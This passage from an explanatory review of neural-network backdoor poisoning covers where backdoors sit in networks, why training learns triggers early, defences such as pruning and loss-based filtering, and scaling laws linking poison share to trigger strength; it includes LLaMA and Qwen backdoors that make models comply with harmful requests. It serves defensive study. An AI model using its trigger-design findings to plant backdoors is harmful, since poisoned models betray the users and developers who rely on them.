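For the network to classify more than 99.8% of clean examples correctly, η must be at least 3/√d. The trigger unit's weight must then exceed 3√d/(ψ − c). With 3,072 ordinary inputs and a trigger one noise unit above the threshold, this lower bound is 166, compared with a weight of 1 for the other two units.

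The trigger needs such a large weight because its single input has to outweigh the combined evidence for the true class from thousands of other inputs, each of which needs only a small weight. A trigger that covers many pixels could use a smaller weight for each one.

Some of the difference between 166 and 1 depends on how Chan and Ong scaled the network's weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and threshold by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged, so a large output weight means little by itself. This rescaling also leaves unchanged the product of the weights along each path from input to output, and that product is still at least 166 times as large along the trigger's path as along the path from an ordinary input.

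Chan and Ong chose these weights by hand, so their derivation shows what a backdoor of this form requires but doesn't show that gradient descent produces one. They say other researchers have observed larger weights on trigger units in deep networks, but they cite no study.

### Filters and units in trained networks

The first evidence from trained networks came from *BadNets* in 2017. Its digit classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The first layer had 16 filters of 5×5 weights. When Gu and colleagues displayed the filters as images, some appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, whether it was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels.

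Those networks had learned to classify each triggered digit as the next digit up, and 9 as 0, which is harder than assigning them all to one class. Their average error on triggered digits was only 0.56%. A linear classifier cannot learn this rule, for the same reason that it could not use one trigger to swap 7s and 1s. The trigger would have to raise the score for 1 relative to 0, for 2 relative to 1, and so on back to 0, but these ten differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The hidden layers must therefore have combined the trigger with the digit, and a filter that detects the bright pixel can only be the first part of such a backdoor.

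Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the sticker in their traffic-sign network. They suggest that because the signs and their stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, the network may have built its detector over several layers from edges and patches of colour. But in the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of units that were active, on average, only when the sticker was present. The sticker hardly affected the other units.

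They then kept the convolutional layers, replaced the later layers and trained the new ones on clean Swedish traffic signs. The same groups of units responded to the sticker. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started from clean weights. Nothing in the Swedish training linked the sticker to a label, yet the detector still lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker. This is stronger evidence than a picture of average activity that the detector is in the convolutional layers.

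### What happens when units are removed

If a backdoor depends on units that clean inputs do not activate, removing those units should disable it without harming the intended task. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this on networks for face, speech and traffic-sign recognition. They measured how active each unit in the last convolutional layer was on clean inputs, then removed units one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4 percentage points.

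The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Removal went through roughly three phases. The first units removed were inactive on all inputs, and removing them made no difference. The next units were active only when the trigger was present, and removing them sharply reduced attack success. After that, clean accuracy began to fall.

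This experiment suggests that much of the backdoor lay in units the clean task did not need. People often cite it as evidence that a backdoor sits in a few neurons, but it does not show how many units belonged to the backdoor. Attack success fell sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units, many of which were probably idle. In the traffic-sign network, a third of the attack survived pruning. Liu and colleagues also built a backdoor that used the same units as the clean task, and pruning alone did not remove it.

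A later paper, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), disturbed a network's units in the way that most harmed its performance, which tended to set off the backdoor. It then removed the units that proved most sensitive. Attack success fell sharply, and accuracy on clean data remained high. Ordinary pruning did worse because the backdoor units were mixed with units the network needed for its normal task.

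Newer methods trace whole paths through the network instead of examining single units. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, use the fact that a network whose units replace negative values with zero is linear for any one input. Removing the units at zero leaves the active paths, which are chains of weights that lead from an input value through active units to the output. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products for all paths from an input value gives that value's slope, much like a weight in a linear classifier. The slope times the input value is that value's contribution to the output.

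Høyheim and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights to separate malicious from harmless network traffic. The trigger was a value of 66 for the maximum "time to live" of the packets in a connection, a field that otherwise ranged from 62 to 64. The trigger appeared in 1% of the data, and half of that 1% was malicious traffic relabelled as harmless. When they grouped the connections that the network classified as harmless by their contributions, one group contained 3,233 connections, all with the value 66. The time-to-live field had an abnormally strong influence in that group, as expected from Chan and Ong's path argument.

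They then zeroed the first-layer weights on the paths this group commonly used from the triggered field. Accuracy on malicious traffic with the trigger rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, while accuracy on malicious traffic without it fell from 91.34% to 90.91%. In a second experiment with a two-field trigger, the same method raised accuracy on triggered malicious traffic from 0% to 90.48%.

The recovery is unsurprising, since a trigger cannot affect a network that no longer uses the field containing it. The more informative result is that the clean task hardly depended on those weights. The experiment does not show how many units in the deeper layers took part, and it used a single dataset of simulated attacks and a backdoor that the researchers had planted themselves. They also warn that their method cannot distinguish a planted trigger from strong overfitting.

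*SafeSeek* (2026) reports a similar separation in much larger models. It identified a small set of components in backdoored language models from the LLaMA and Qwen families. Removing these components brought attack success close to zero and left general ability roughly unchanged, both for a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests and for one that made it mislabel text. The backdoors therefore needed these components, but others may also have been involved, because removing one part of a mechanism can disable all of it.

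### Backdoors that share their units

Other backdoors are harder to separate from the rest of the network. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored language models and tested whether pruning damages a backdoor before it damages general ability. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

One type of backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads lowered average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell proportionally less, to between 43% and 45%, about three quarters of its original value. Hughes and colleagues infer that this backdoor occupied a sparser part of the network than general knowledge did.

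Another type of backdoor made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. The same kind of pruning lowered its attack success from 46% to about 26% and the model's MMLU score from 58% to about 44%. Measured from the level of guessing, both fell by a little over 40%, so pruning damaged the backdoor no more than it damaged the model's knowledge. On the same scale, the refusal backdoor lost between half and two thirds of its success, while knowledge again fell by about 40%. The two types therefore differ, but only modestly, and the refusal backdoor was weak to begin with.

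When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of the weights or components, the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models scored no better than chance on MMLU. They interpreted this to mean that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. However, another language model rated the tone, and text from a badly damaged model may seem negative with or without a trigger. The result at 50% removal is better evidence that the backdoor is spread across the network.

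*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that pruning failed more clearly in spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The attacker altered only the inputs and left all the labels correct. Pruning removed units in order of their activity on clean data, as Liu and colleagues had done, and stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Attack success did not change in three of the network and dataset combinations. The largest drops in the others were 25 and 28 points, but these varied so much between training runs that *Temporal Poisoning* attributes them to chance.

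Its explanation is that correctly labelled poison leads a network to learn the trigger in units that already serve the clean task, so pruning has no idle units to remove. The pruning test supports only the claim that the backdoor did not depend on units with low activation on clean data. But the full explanation fits the earlier contrast between the red square and the horse tag. A network trained on false labels needs a trigger detector that can outweigh the ordinary features, but when the labels are correct, the same units can respond to both the trigger and the object.

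## Why training often learns the trigger before the real features

Networks usually learn the trigger while they still misclassify many clean pictures. Once the network can predict the 500 false labels from the red square, the mislabelled pictures produce little error that would make it memorise them individually.

### Why the trigger gets a head start

Gradient descent combines the gradients from many examples. All poisoned examples contain the same trigger and carry the same label, so their gradients shift the weights that respond to it in the same direction. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* contrasts this with clean examples, whose varied features produce gradients that partly cancel. Adding 500 identical gradients gives a total 500 times as large as one of them, while adding 500 equally large gradients in unrelated directions gives a total only about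 22 times as large, the square root of 500.

A trigger needs more than consistency to be learned before the real features. In the two-weight example, the classifier learns the real signal first because it is as consistent as the trigger and far more common. Starting from zero weights, with p = 0.05 and a = 2, the first step increases the signal weight by 1 − 2p = 0.9 and the trigger weight by pa = 0.1. The output for an average poisoned example then moves by −0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, away from its false label.

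Photographs are different because no single feature marks every dog. Suppose the signal comes in K kinds, each with its own weight, and each example contains only one of them. The push on each signal weight shrinks to 0.9/K, while the trigger weight still gets 0.1. The first step then moves the outputs toward their labels by

clean example: 0.9/K

poisoned example: pa² − 0.9/K

With K = 20, these are 0.045 and 0.155, so training fits the poisoned examples more than three times as fast. The order reverses at K = 9. So whether training learns the trigger first depends on p, a and how varied the natural features are.

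The trigger is also simpler than the real features. A network can detect a red square with a few units, while recognising a dog takes several layers that build on one another. Gradient descent tends to learn simple predictive features before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias.

The trigger's advantage also depends on the clean data. If every frog in the training data were mislabelled as a dog, the network could learn that frogs are dogs and ignore the square. Clean frogs contradict that rule, which leaves the square as the best remaining predictor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested this on handwritten digits and found that clean examples of the poisoned digit tied the wrong answer to the trigger but did not create it.

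### The loss on poisoned examples falls first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared how quickly networks learn clean and poisoned examples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small network and plotted the average loss on each type of example. In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes over the training set). In six, it was almost zero after two epochs. With the BadNets trigger, it fell faster as the poison fraction rose from 1% to 5% to 10%.

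They also conclude that stronger attacks make the loss fall faster. The loss did fall slowest for the three attacks with the lowest success rates, but two of those rates were above 99%, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from the third attack, which had a success rate of 88.5%.

*DLP* (2024) reports the same order in training accuracy for an attack with false labels and one with correct labels. The result for correct labels is harder to interpret, because a network can reach high accuracy on correctly labelled pictures without learning the trigger.

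Li and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite, with networks more accurate on clean examples early in training. They point out that it covered only simple BadNets attacks, but their own experiment also included BadNets, so this does not resolve the conflict. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe a defence that trains on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that these are clean, and note that this assumption held up in tests. The calculation with K kinds of signal suggests that either order can occur.

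A network that learns the trigger early still processes the rest of the picture. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) estimated how much information a network's internal features hold about its input. The amount rose quickly, then fell as the network discarded redundant detail. It stayed higher for the target class than for the others, entirely because of the poisoned examples. The paper's explanation is that the network encodes both the trigger and the original content of these pictures.

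### Using low loss to find the poison

Sorting examples by loss is a poor way to find the poisoned ones with ordinary training. Li and colleagues used the BadNets trigger with p = 0.1 and, after 20 epochs, took the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, compared with 89% on German traffic signs. By then, the network had learned many clean examples as well as the poisoned ones.

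Changing the training procedure separated poisoned examples sharply from clean ones. Whenever the loss on an example dropped below 0.5, the new procedure pushed it back up. The loss on clean examples stayed around 0.5, while the loss on poisoned examples fell below it anyway. On all three datasets, the 1% of examples with the lowest loss were all poisoned. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later defences that refine this idea.

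Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, concentrate the poisoned examples instead. They blended a faint cartoon picture into 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a network and kept the half of the training set with the lowest loss. If that half keeps every poisoned example, 20% of it is poisoned, which is the maximum possible. A new network trained on this half gave even more of the poisoned examples a low loss. Raising the loss on the discarded half at the same time further sharpened the contrast between poisoned and clean examples.

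Their full method repeats these steps for 20 rounds to produce a network that specialises in the backdoor, then uses that network to find the poisoned examples. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common image network, the method caught 99.7% of the poisoned examples on average. Retraining on the remaining data cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to about 1% and barely changed accuracy on clean inputs.

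However, about a third of the pictures the method set aside were clean. Many clean pictures of the target class are hard to separate from the poisoned ones, because a network that readily predicts "dog" also has a low loss on real dogs. Zhao and Wressnegger use a network from the first round, which can still do the clean task to some extent, to recover some of these pictures.

The order can also reverse. Zhao and Wressnegger compare their method with an older defence that trains a network's features for 1,000 epochs without labels, then fits only the last layer to the labels. In this last stage, the network learns clean examples faster than poisoned ones. Training without labels doesn't teach the network to link the trigger to "dog", so a frog with a red square probably still produces mostly frog-like features.

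This reversal is not consistent across datasets. The older defence treats the half of the data with the highest loss as suspect, so it would catch 50% of the poison by chance. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, it caught 60% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, it caught less than 5% for every attack, so nearly all the poisoned examples were again in the low-loss half. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to that dataset's natural features being hard to learn.

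### A side branch that picks up the trigger

If networks learn the trigger first because it is simple, a simpler part of a network should learn it before a more complex part does. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested this by adding a two-layer side branch to a deeper image network. The branch ran straight from the image to the final classifier, and the combined network averaged the predictions of the two routes. During five epochs of training on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main route for all five attacks.

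After one epoch of training with the BadNets trigger, the side branch grouped most poisoned images tightly together, while the main route scattered them, often near their true classes.

At first, the gradients at the outputs of the side branch and the main route were about equal for both clean and poisoned examples. Over the next six epochs, the side branch's gradient for poisoned examples became more than 20 times as large as the main route's with the BadNets trigger, and more than 1,000 times as large with some triggers on correctly labelled pictures. For clean examples, the ratio stayed near 1.

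The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of simplicity, because the side branch also contained an attention mechanism, which amplifies informative regions of the picture. This mechanism was meant to help the branch find the trigger, so it may account for part of the large ratio.

The main route also learned the trigger as training went on, despite the side branch's early lead. Without extra loss terms to keep the routes separate, the main route's attack success rate averaged 90.8% across five attacks, compared with 0.5% with all of these terms. The terms mattered most for complex triggers, such as one that slightly warps the whole picture and one that differs from picture to picture, because the side branch had trouble learning these reliably in the early epochs.

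### A trigger is also a feature

Low loss doesn't reliably separate poisoned examples from natural ones, because many natural examples are also easy to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any method for detecting poisoned examples faces a similar problem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a new picture then made the network more likely to classify it as "cat".

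Pictures of cats in hats could come from an attacker using the hat as a trigger or from an honest photographer who likes them, with much the same images and labels in both cases. A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same result for both, so it would be wrong about one of them. Every defence must therefore assume something about the natural data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal features, but attackers have found ways around that. Others assume that the trigger is a small change to the picture, which excludes triggers like a hat. Poisoned examples also don't have to reduce accuracy on clean pictures, especially if their labels are correct.

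Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength by how much one more example containing it changes the trained network:

g(k) = average output on examples with the feature, when exactly k training examples contain it

strength: s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here is the margin by which the network prefers the labelled class. For a backdoor to work, g must be low when no training example carries the trigger and high when all the poisoned examples are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

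To check the assumption, they trained 100,000 networks in each of eight settings on random parts of CIFAR-10, usually half of it. They then scored every training example by how much the networks' output on it depended on the number of poisoned examples in the training set. In seven settings, a randomly chosen poisoned example scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where p was 0.05, the figure was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

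With about 1,235 poisoned examples in each half of the data, the backdoor in that setting was already saturated. A few more or fewer made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99%. According to the argument, there must be a steep rise at some number of examples, but it need not be the number where the method measures it.

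That check used the true list of poisoned examples, but the actual defence has to search for them without it. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 83% and 85% in every setting. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The assumption also requires every natural feature to be weaker than the trigger, which the argument does not prove. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. That is reasonable for security, but filtering out strong natural features can hurt the intended task. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, for which one more picture quickly improves accuracy. A filter that removed such pictures would discard useful information about the breed.

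### Room for a second rule

According to Manoj and Blum, whether a model can hold a backdoor depends on its memorisation capacity, the room it has left after learning the true task. More exactly, this capacity is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that models of a given type can label in any way we like while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly.

For example, suppose a classifier on the numbers from 0 to 1 can switch its answer at most d times, and the true rule needs only s switches. Memorising one exception takes two extra switches, one to the wrong answer and one back, so the classifier can memorise at least (d − s)/2 exceptions, rounded down.

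For linear classifiers, spare capacity comes from directions in which the clean data don't vary. The corner pixel in *BadNets*, which is dark in every clean image, is one such direction. If the clean data vary in only s of d directions, the spare capacity is at least d − s. If they vary in every direction, it can be zero.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed, by their definition, if and only if the triggers available to the attacker can reach at least one such set. They assume that some model of the given type classifies all clean data correctly and that the learner picks a model with as few training errors as possible.

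In the hand-worked linear example, the backdoor was also far stronger when the clean data left the trigger direction unused than when noise filled it. The theory doesn't cover the noisy version because its classes overlap, but poisoning still had some effect there. A lack of unused directions may therefore weaken a backdoor without preventing it.

Manoj and Blum prove that a linear classifier cannot reach zero loss on sufficiently poisoned data if its weights are limited in size and the trigger is no larger than the gap between the classes. The limit on weights works against the backdoor, much as regularisation did in the linear case, so under the capacity account the warning sign is loss that training cannot remove. Flexible networks fit poisoned examples easily, and Li and colleagues instead look for an unusually fast drop in the loss on those examples.

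The network's preference for simple features is a likelier reason than its capacity that a few hundred poisoned examples are enough. The number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum's proof requires does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of a given type can label in every possible way. For a deep network, the VC dimension is far larger than 500. Capacity also does not explain which rule the network learns first.

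The accounts also differ on what happens when p rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Li and colleagues' loss curves fall faster, while the strength that Khaddaj and colleagues measure can drop to zero because the backdoor is saturated. The model's capacity stays the same because it depends on the model, the clean data and the available triggers, not on the number of poisoned examples.

A trigger seems to need little of a network's capacity. Without any defence, the smaller of Zhao and Wressnegger's two CIFAR-10 networks averaged 89.6% clean accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the larger one. But it learned the triggers almost as completely, with an average attack success of 99.5%, compared with almost 100%.

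## How the shortcut grows with the share of poisoned examples in classifiers

Adding poisoned examples strengthens the shortcut, but each addition has a smaller effect than the last. The strength of the trigger matters as much as the share of examples that carry it. Both effects are easy to calculate in the two-weight classifier, because its trigger weight and signal weight are simple formulas in p and a.

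### More examples, same trigger

For the trigger strength used before, a = 2, the formulas give these values:

| Poison fraction | Trigger weight | Signal weight | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 84.1% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.029 | 0.490 | 84.1% | 19% |
| 5% | 0.121 | 0.456 | 83.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.203 | 0.420 | 81.6% | 49% |
| 20% | 0.302 | 0.360 | 77.8% | 70% |

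At first the trigger weight grows almost in proportion to p, the share of poisoned examples. Raising p from 1% to 5% makes the weight 4.2 times as large. Growth then slows, and doubling p from 10% to 20% increases the weight by only half. As the weight grows, each poisoned example pushes it up less and the clean examples push it down harder.

Attack success levels off less than the trigger weight does because the signal weight is also falling, which leaves less evidence for the trigger to outweigh.

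When the share of poisoned examples, p, is small, attack success rises in proportion to p, while the loss of clean accuracy grows with p squared. At p = 1%, poisoning raises attack success by 3 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.04 points. At 5%, it raises attack success by 17 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.8. Seddik and Seddik prove the same pattern for their quadratic neuron, with and without the squared feature, and conclude that a small attack has no first-order effect that a defender could detect.

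That holds only for the average over both classes. Their proof shows that the false labels shift the classifier's constant term, which changes the accuracy of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, each proportional to p. With the class distance used here, p = 1% lowers accuracy by about 1 point on the class that the attacker wants to convert and raises it by about 1 point on the target class. An owner who measured each class separately on enough test data could see the change, much as the results on clean speed-limit signs revealed one of the backdoors in *BadNets*.

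Flynn and colleagues show that when the trigger is strong, increasing the share of poisoned examples can reduce the trigger weight. In the worked example with a = 8, the weight rises to 0.167 at p = 25%, then falls to 0.164 at p = 40%. The attack success rate still rises from 98% to 99% because the signal weight falls faster than the trigger weight.

### Fewer examples, stronger trigger

A convenient milestone is the point where the centre of the triggered class changes sides, which means that half of the triggered inputs from class −1 get the attacker's answer. This happens when the trigger's contribution, a times the trigger weight, equals the signal weight. Putting in the two formulas and simplifying gives

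p(2 − p)a² = 1 − 2p

With no trigger, a is zero and the equation gives p = 50%, so the attacker would have to relabel all of class −1. The required share drops to 10.4% for a = 2, 3.0% for a = 4 and 0.77% for a = 8. Doubling a divides the share by almost four, and the factor approaches four as the share gets smaller. When p is small, the equation becomes a ≈ 1/√(2p).

Seddik and Seddik turn this trade into a general law. They ask how strong the trigger must be to reach a given success rate at a given poison fraction, and find that the answer depends on whether the network learns its features:

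fixed features: required a grows as p^(−1/2)

feature learning: required a grows as p^(−1/4)

The exponents follow from the trigger's two contributions to the output, pa² through the linear part and pa⁴ through a detector, where p is the share of poisoned examples and a is the trigger's strength. To keep the success rate the same, the attacker has to hold pa² constant for a linear classifier and pa⁴ constant for a network with a detector. With a hundredth of the poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only 3.2 times as strong for the network with a detector.

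In the worked example, a success rate of 50% requires roughly these strengths, in units of the noise:

| Poison fraction | Linear classifier | Quadratic neuron aligned with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 5.6 |
| 0.01% | 71 | 10 |

The advantage of feature learning grows as the share of poisoned examples falls. An estimate of the danger based on a linear model would be off by a factor of about two when 1% of the examples are poisoned, and about seven when 0.01% are.

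The quarter-power law describes the limit of very rare poison, and at higher poison shares it can underestimate the trigger strength an attacker needs. At p = 1%, for example, it predicts 90% success at a strength of 5.0, but the exact formulas give about 80%. The detector squares its input, so it also amplifies the noise that comes with the trigger.

Neither kind of classifier reaches 100% in this model. However strong the trigger is, training raises the average output on the poisoned examples only to their label, +1, and noise in the signal still pushes some outputs below zero. When poison is rare, the ceiling in the worked example is 97.7%, which is the lowest for any distance between the classes. Feature learning reaches the same ceiling with a weaker trigger.

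The law also assumes that the network has found the trigger direction. If the network has found it only partly, the trigger works through both routes, and the attacker benefits from whichever is more effective. The detector takes over when the overlap reaches roughly the fourth root of the poisoned share of the source class, the class that the poisoned examples come from. This threshold is the 0.56 mentioned earlier for p = 5%, and it falls to 0.38 for p = 1% and 0.12 for p = 0.01%. So when poison is rare, even a poorly aligned feature is enough for the detector to take over. But rarer examples also turn the feature toward the trigger more weakly, and Seddik and Seddik tested the learned direction only at p = 5% and with unlimited data. Whether a real network would still align its features at 0.01% is an open question.

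Both laws concern the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so if the training set grows tenfold and the trigger stays the same, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples under either law. Seddik and Seddik offer the quarter-power law as a mechanism for the nearly constant counts that Souly and colleagues found in language models. The law can explain only part of that result, because an attacker who kept the count constant in a training set ten times as large would still need a trigger 1.8 times as strong.

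### How well the two laws have held up in tests

Seddik and Seddik compared their formulas with trained models on four datasets: synthetic data, handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They poisoned between 1% and 36% of the source class, which is 0.5% to 18% of the training set, and searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. On all four datasets, the required strength fell as the poison fraction rose, at close to the predicted rates, with exponents near −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

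This is weaker support than it may seem, because the models never trained on actual pictures. For the image datasets, they trained on 10,000 artificial examples drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that matched the average of each class and how the pixels vary together. The agreement therefore shows that the formulas hold for a limited sample of the kind of data they assume, with realistic averages and variances.

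They also list success rates at fixed settings. On MNIST, with 1% of the source class poisoned (p = 0.5%) and a trigger of strength 1, the success rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it. Clean accuracy also differed, at 97% with feature learning and 85% without it. According to the theory, both versions should be equally accurate on clean data, so the trigger detector can't be the only difference between them.

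On the synthetic data both versions had a clean accuracy of 93%, which makes for a fairer comparison:

| Share of source class poisoned | Trigger strength | Success with feature learning | Success with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 3 | 30% | 14% |
| 1% | 5 | 70% | 33% |
| 5% | 3 | 67% | 43% |
| 5% | 5 | 92% | 74% |

At strength 1, feature learning gives no advantage, and with 5% of the source class poisoned it does slightly worse than fixed features, at 10% against 12%. With stronger triggers, it roughly doubles the success rate when poison is rare. However, the 33% for fixed features doesn't fit the theory, which predicts about 14% for a linear classifier under these conditions. For the quadratic neuron, the theory predicts 68%, close to the 70% in the table. If the fixed-feature results came from a network with many frozen units instead of a linear classifier,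 that would explain both this mismatch and the accuracy gap on MNIST, because such a network can build a weak detector. With the stronger triggers, feature learning did at least as well as fixed features in every comparison on all four datasets, in line with the ordinary networks described earlier. The exact exponents have much less support outside the model that produced them.

### When a stronger training trigger weakens the backdoor

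Under the law, a stronger trigger makes up for fewer examples. Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues vary only the training trigger and conclude that, beyond a certain point, making it stronger makes the attack less successful. This doesn't contradict the law, because they keep the test trigger fixed. They have physical attacks in mind, where something like the size of a sticker on a stop sign limits the test trigger but not the doctored training pictures.

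The worked example can show both. At p = 5% the classifier has these trigger weights and success rates:

| Training strength | Trigger weight | Success, test strength 2 | Success, test strength equal to training strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.121 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.163 | 39% | 65% |
| 8 | 0.141 | 35% | 90% |
| 16 | 0.086 | 26% | 97% |

The trigger weight peaks at a training strength of about 4.5 and then declines. Training pushes the output on the poisoned examples up toward +1, and the trigger's contribution to that output is the product of its weight and its strength. A strong trigger therefore needs only a small weight, and a larger weight would only add noise on the clean examples. Past the peak, a test trigger of strength 2 has less effect because the weight is smaller. If the test trigger's strength increases along with the training trigger's, its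 effect still increases despite the smaller weight.

The peak lies at

a² = 2 / (p(2 − p))

or about 1/√p for rare poison. That puts it at a strength of 10 for p = 1% and 2.4 for p = 20%.

The size of the trigger weight is a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. The weight is smaller at a training strength of 16 than at 2, yet the matching trigger succeeds 97% of the time at strength 16 and 33% at strength 2. In Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron, the trigger weight and curvature also fall between strengths 2 and 4 while the success rate rises.

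Flynn and colleagues prove that the peak occurs for squared loss and for a wide class of other losses, including the logistic loss, which many classifiers use. With the logistic loss, an example the classifier already gets right by a large margin barely changes the weights. Very strongly triggered examples soon reach such a margin, and the trigger weight then shrinks toward zero, at a rate of at most about log(a)/a.

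They tested this on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 training pictures and p = 5%. The trigger was a 2×2 patch in the corner. At test time it changed each of the patch's twelve colour values by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in training they varied the change from zero to three times that amount. For both logistic regression and a ResNet-18, average attack success over 25 runs rose to a peak and then fell as the training trigger grew stronger. The logistic regression results also closely matched the theory's numerical predictions. The theory gives no such predictions for the ResNet, and the similar shape of its results doesn't prove the same cause.

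Clean accuracy increased with the strength of the training trigger in both models. The unlimited-data example only partly explains this. A stronger trigger accounts for more of the false labels, so the signal weight recovers further, from 0.45 with no trigger to 0.487 with a very strong one. With unlimited data, this recovery would hardly affect accuracy, because predictions depend only on the ratio of the weights. With limited data, the random scatter in the other weights doesn't shrink, so a larger signal weight is larger relative to the scatter, and accuracy improves.

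### Directions in which the data vary little

All strengths so far are in units of the noise along the trigger, which the worked example set to 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ instead, the trigger weight becomes

t = pa(3 − 2p) / (2σ² + p(2 − p)a²)

and the attack success rate depends on a and σ only through their ratio. Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the trigger. For a trigger of strength 2, it lowers the share needed for 50% success from 10.4% to 3.0%.

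This is why a trigger of a given size is most effective in the direction where the clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues' proof covers squared loss, and they also found the same tendency in their ResNet-18 when they tried 20 trigger directions, from those in which the pictures vary most to those in which they vary least.

Seddik and Seddik's formula also implies that a trigger needs less strength along directions where the clean data vary little. They measure the trigger by T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger direction and Σ describes how the clean data vary, and they show that the required strength is proportional to 1/T. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, T is large where the variance is small. They mistakenly write that triggers along high-variance directions need less strength. The error is in the wording, since the rest of their mathematics follows the formula, but it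 affected their choice of experiment. They placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, where the formula requires the largest trigger.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion without assuming a linear classifier. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), they show that the poison fraction, the direction and size of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data together determine how well an attack works. The best trigger direction is the one in which clean examples become rare most quickly. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can succeed.

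The worked formula shows why. When σ is zero, the trigger's contribution to the output is

a·t = (3 − 2p) / (2 − p)

which no longer contains the trigger strength. It hardly depends on the poison fraction either, and stays close to 1.5 even when p is tiny. The 98% success rate of the earlier noise-free example therefore holds for any trigger and any small share of poisoned examples. With regularisation, a very small trigger or a very small share produces only a weak backdoor.

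Wang and colleagues, however, count an attack as successful if the model's error on clean and triggered inputs stays within some constant factor of a clean model's error as the training set grows, and that factor can be large. Their theorem is more useful for ranking trigger directions than for predicting a success rate.

### Learning curves from 2022

Before these scaling laws, Cinà and colleagues had measured how quickly different classifiers learn a backdoor. They plotted the loss on triggered test inputs against β, the weight they gave to the poisoned examples, and called this plot a backdoor learning curve. Giving each poisoned example a tenth of its normal weight has the same effect on the loss as including a tenth as many of them, so each curve also shows how the backdoor grows with the share of poisoned examples.

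For logistic, ridge and RBF classifiers with 1%, 10% or 20% of the training examples poisoned, these curves fell faster with more poison, a larger or more visible trigger, and weaker regularisation. In flexible classifiers, a small share of poisoned examples was enough to make the loss on triggered inputs drop quickly, while the loss on clean inputs stayed almost constant.

They also fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on the ten classes of Imagenette:

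| Poison fraction | Epochs | ResNet-18 attack success | ResNet-50 attack success | ResNet-18 clean accuracy | ResNet-50 clean accuracy |
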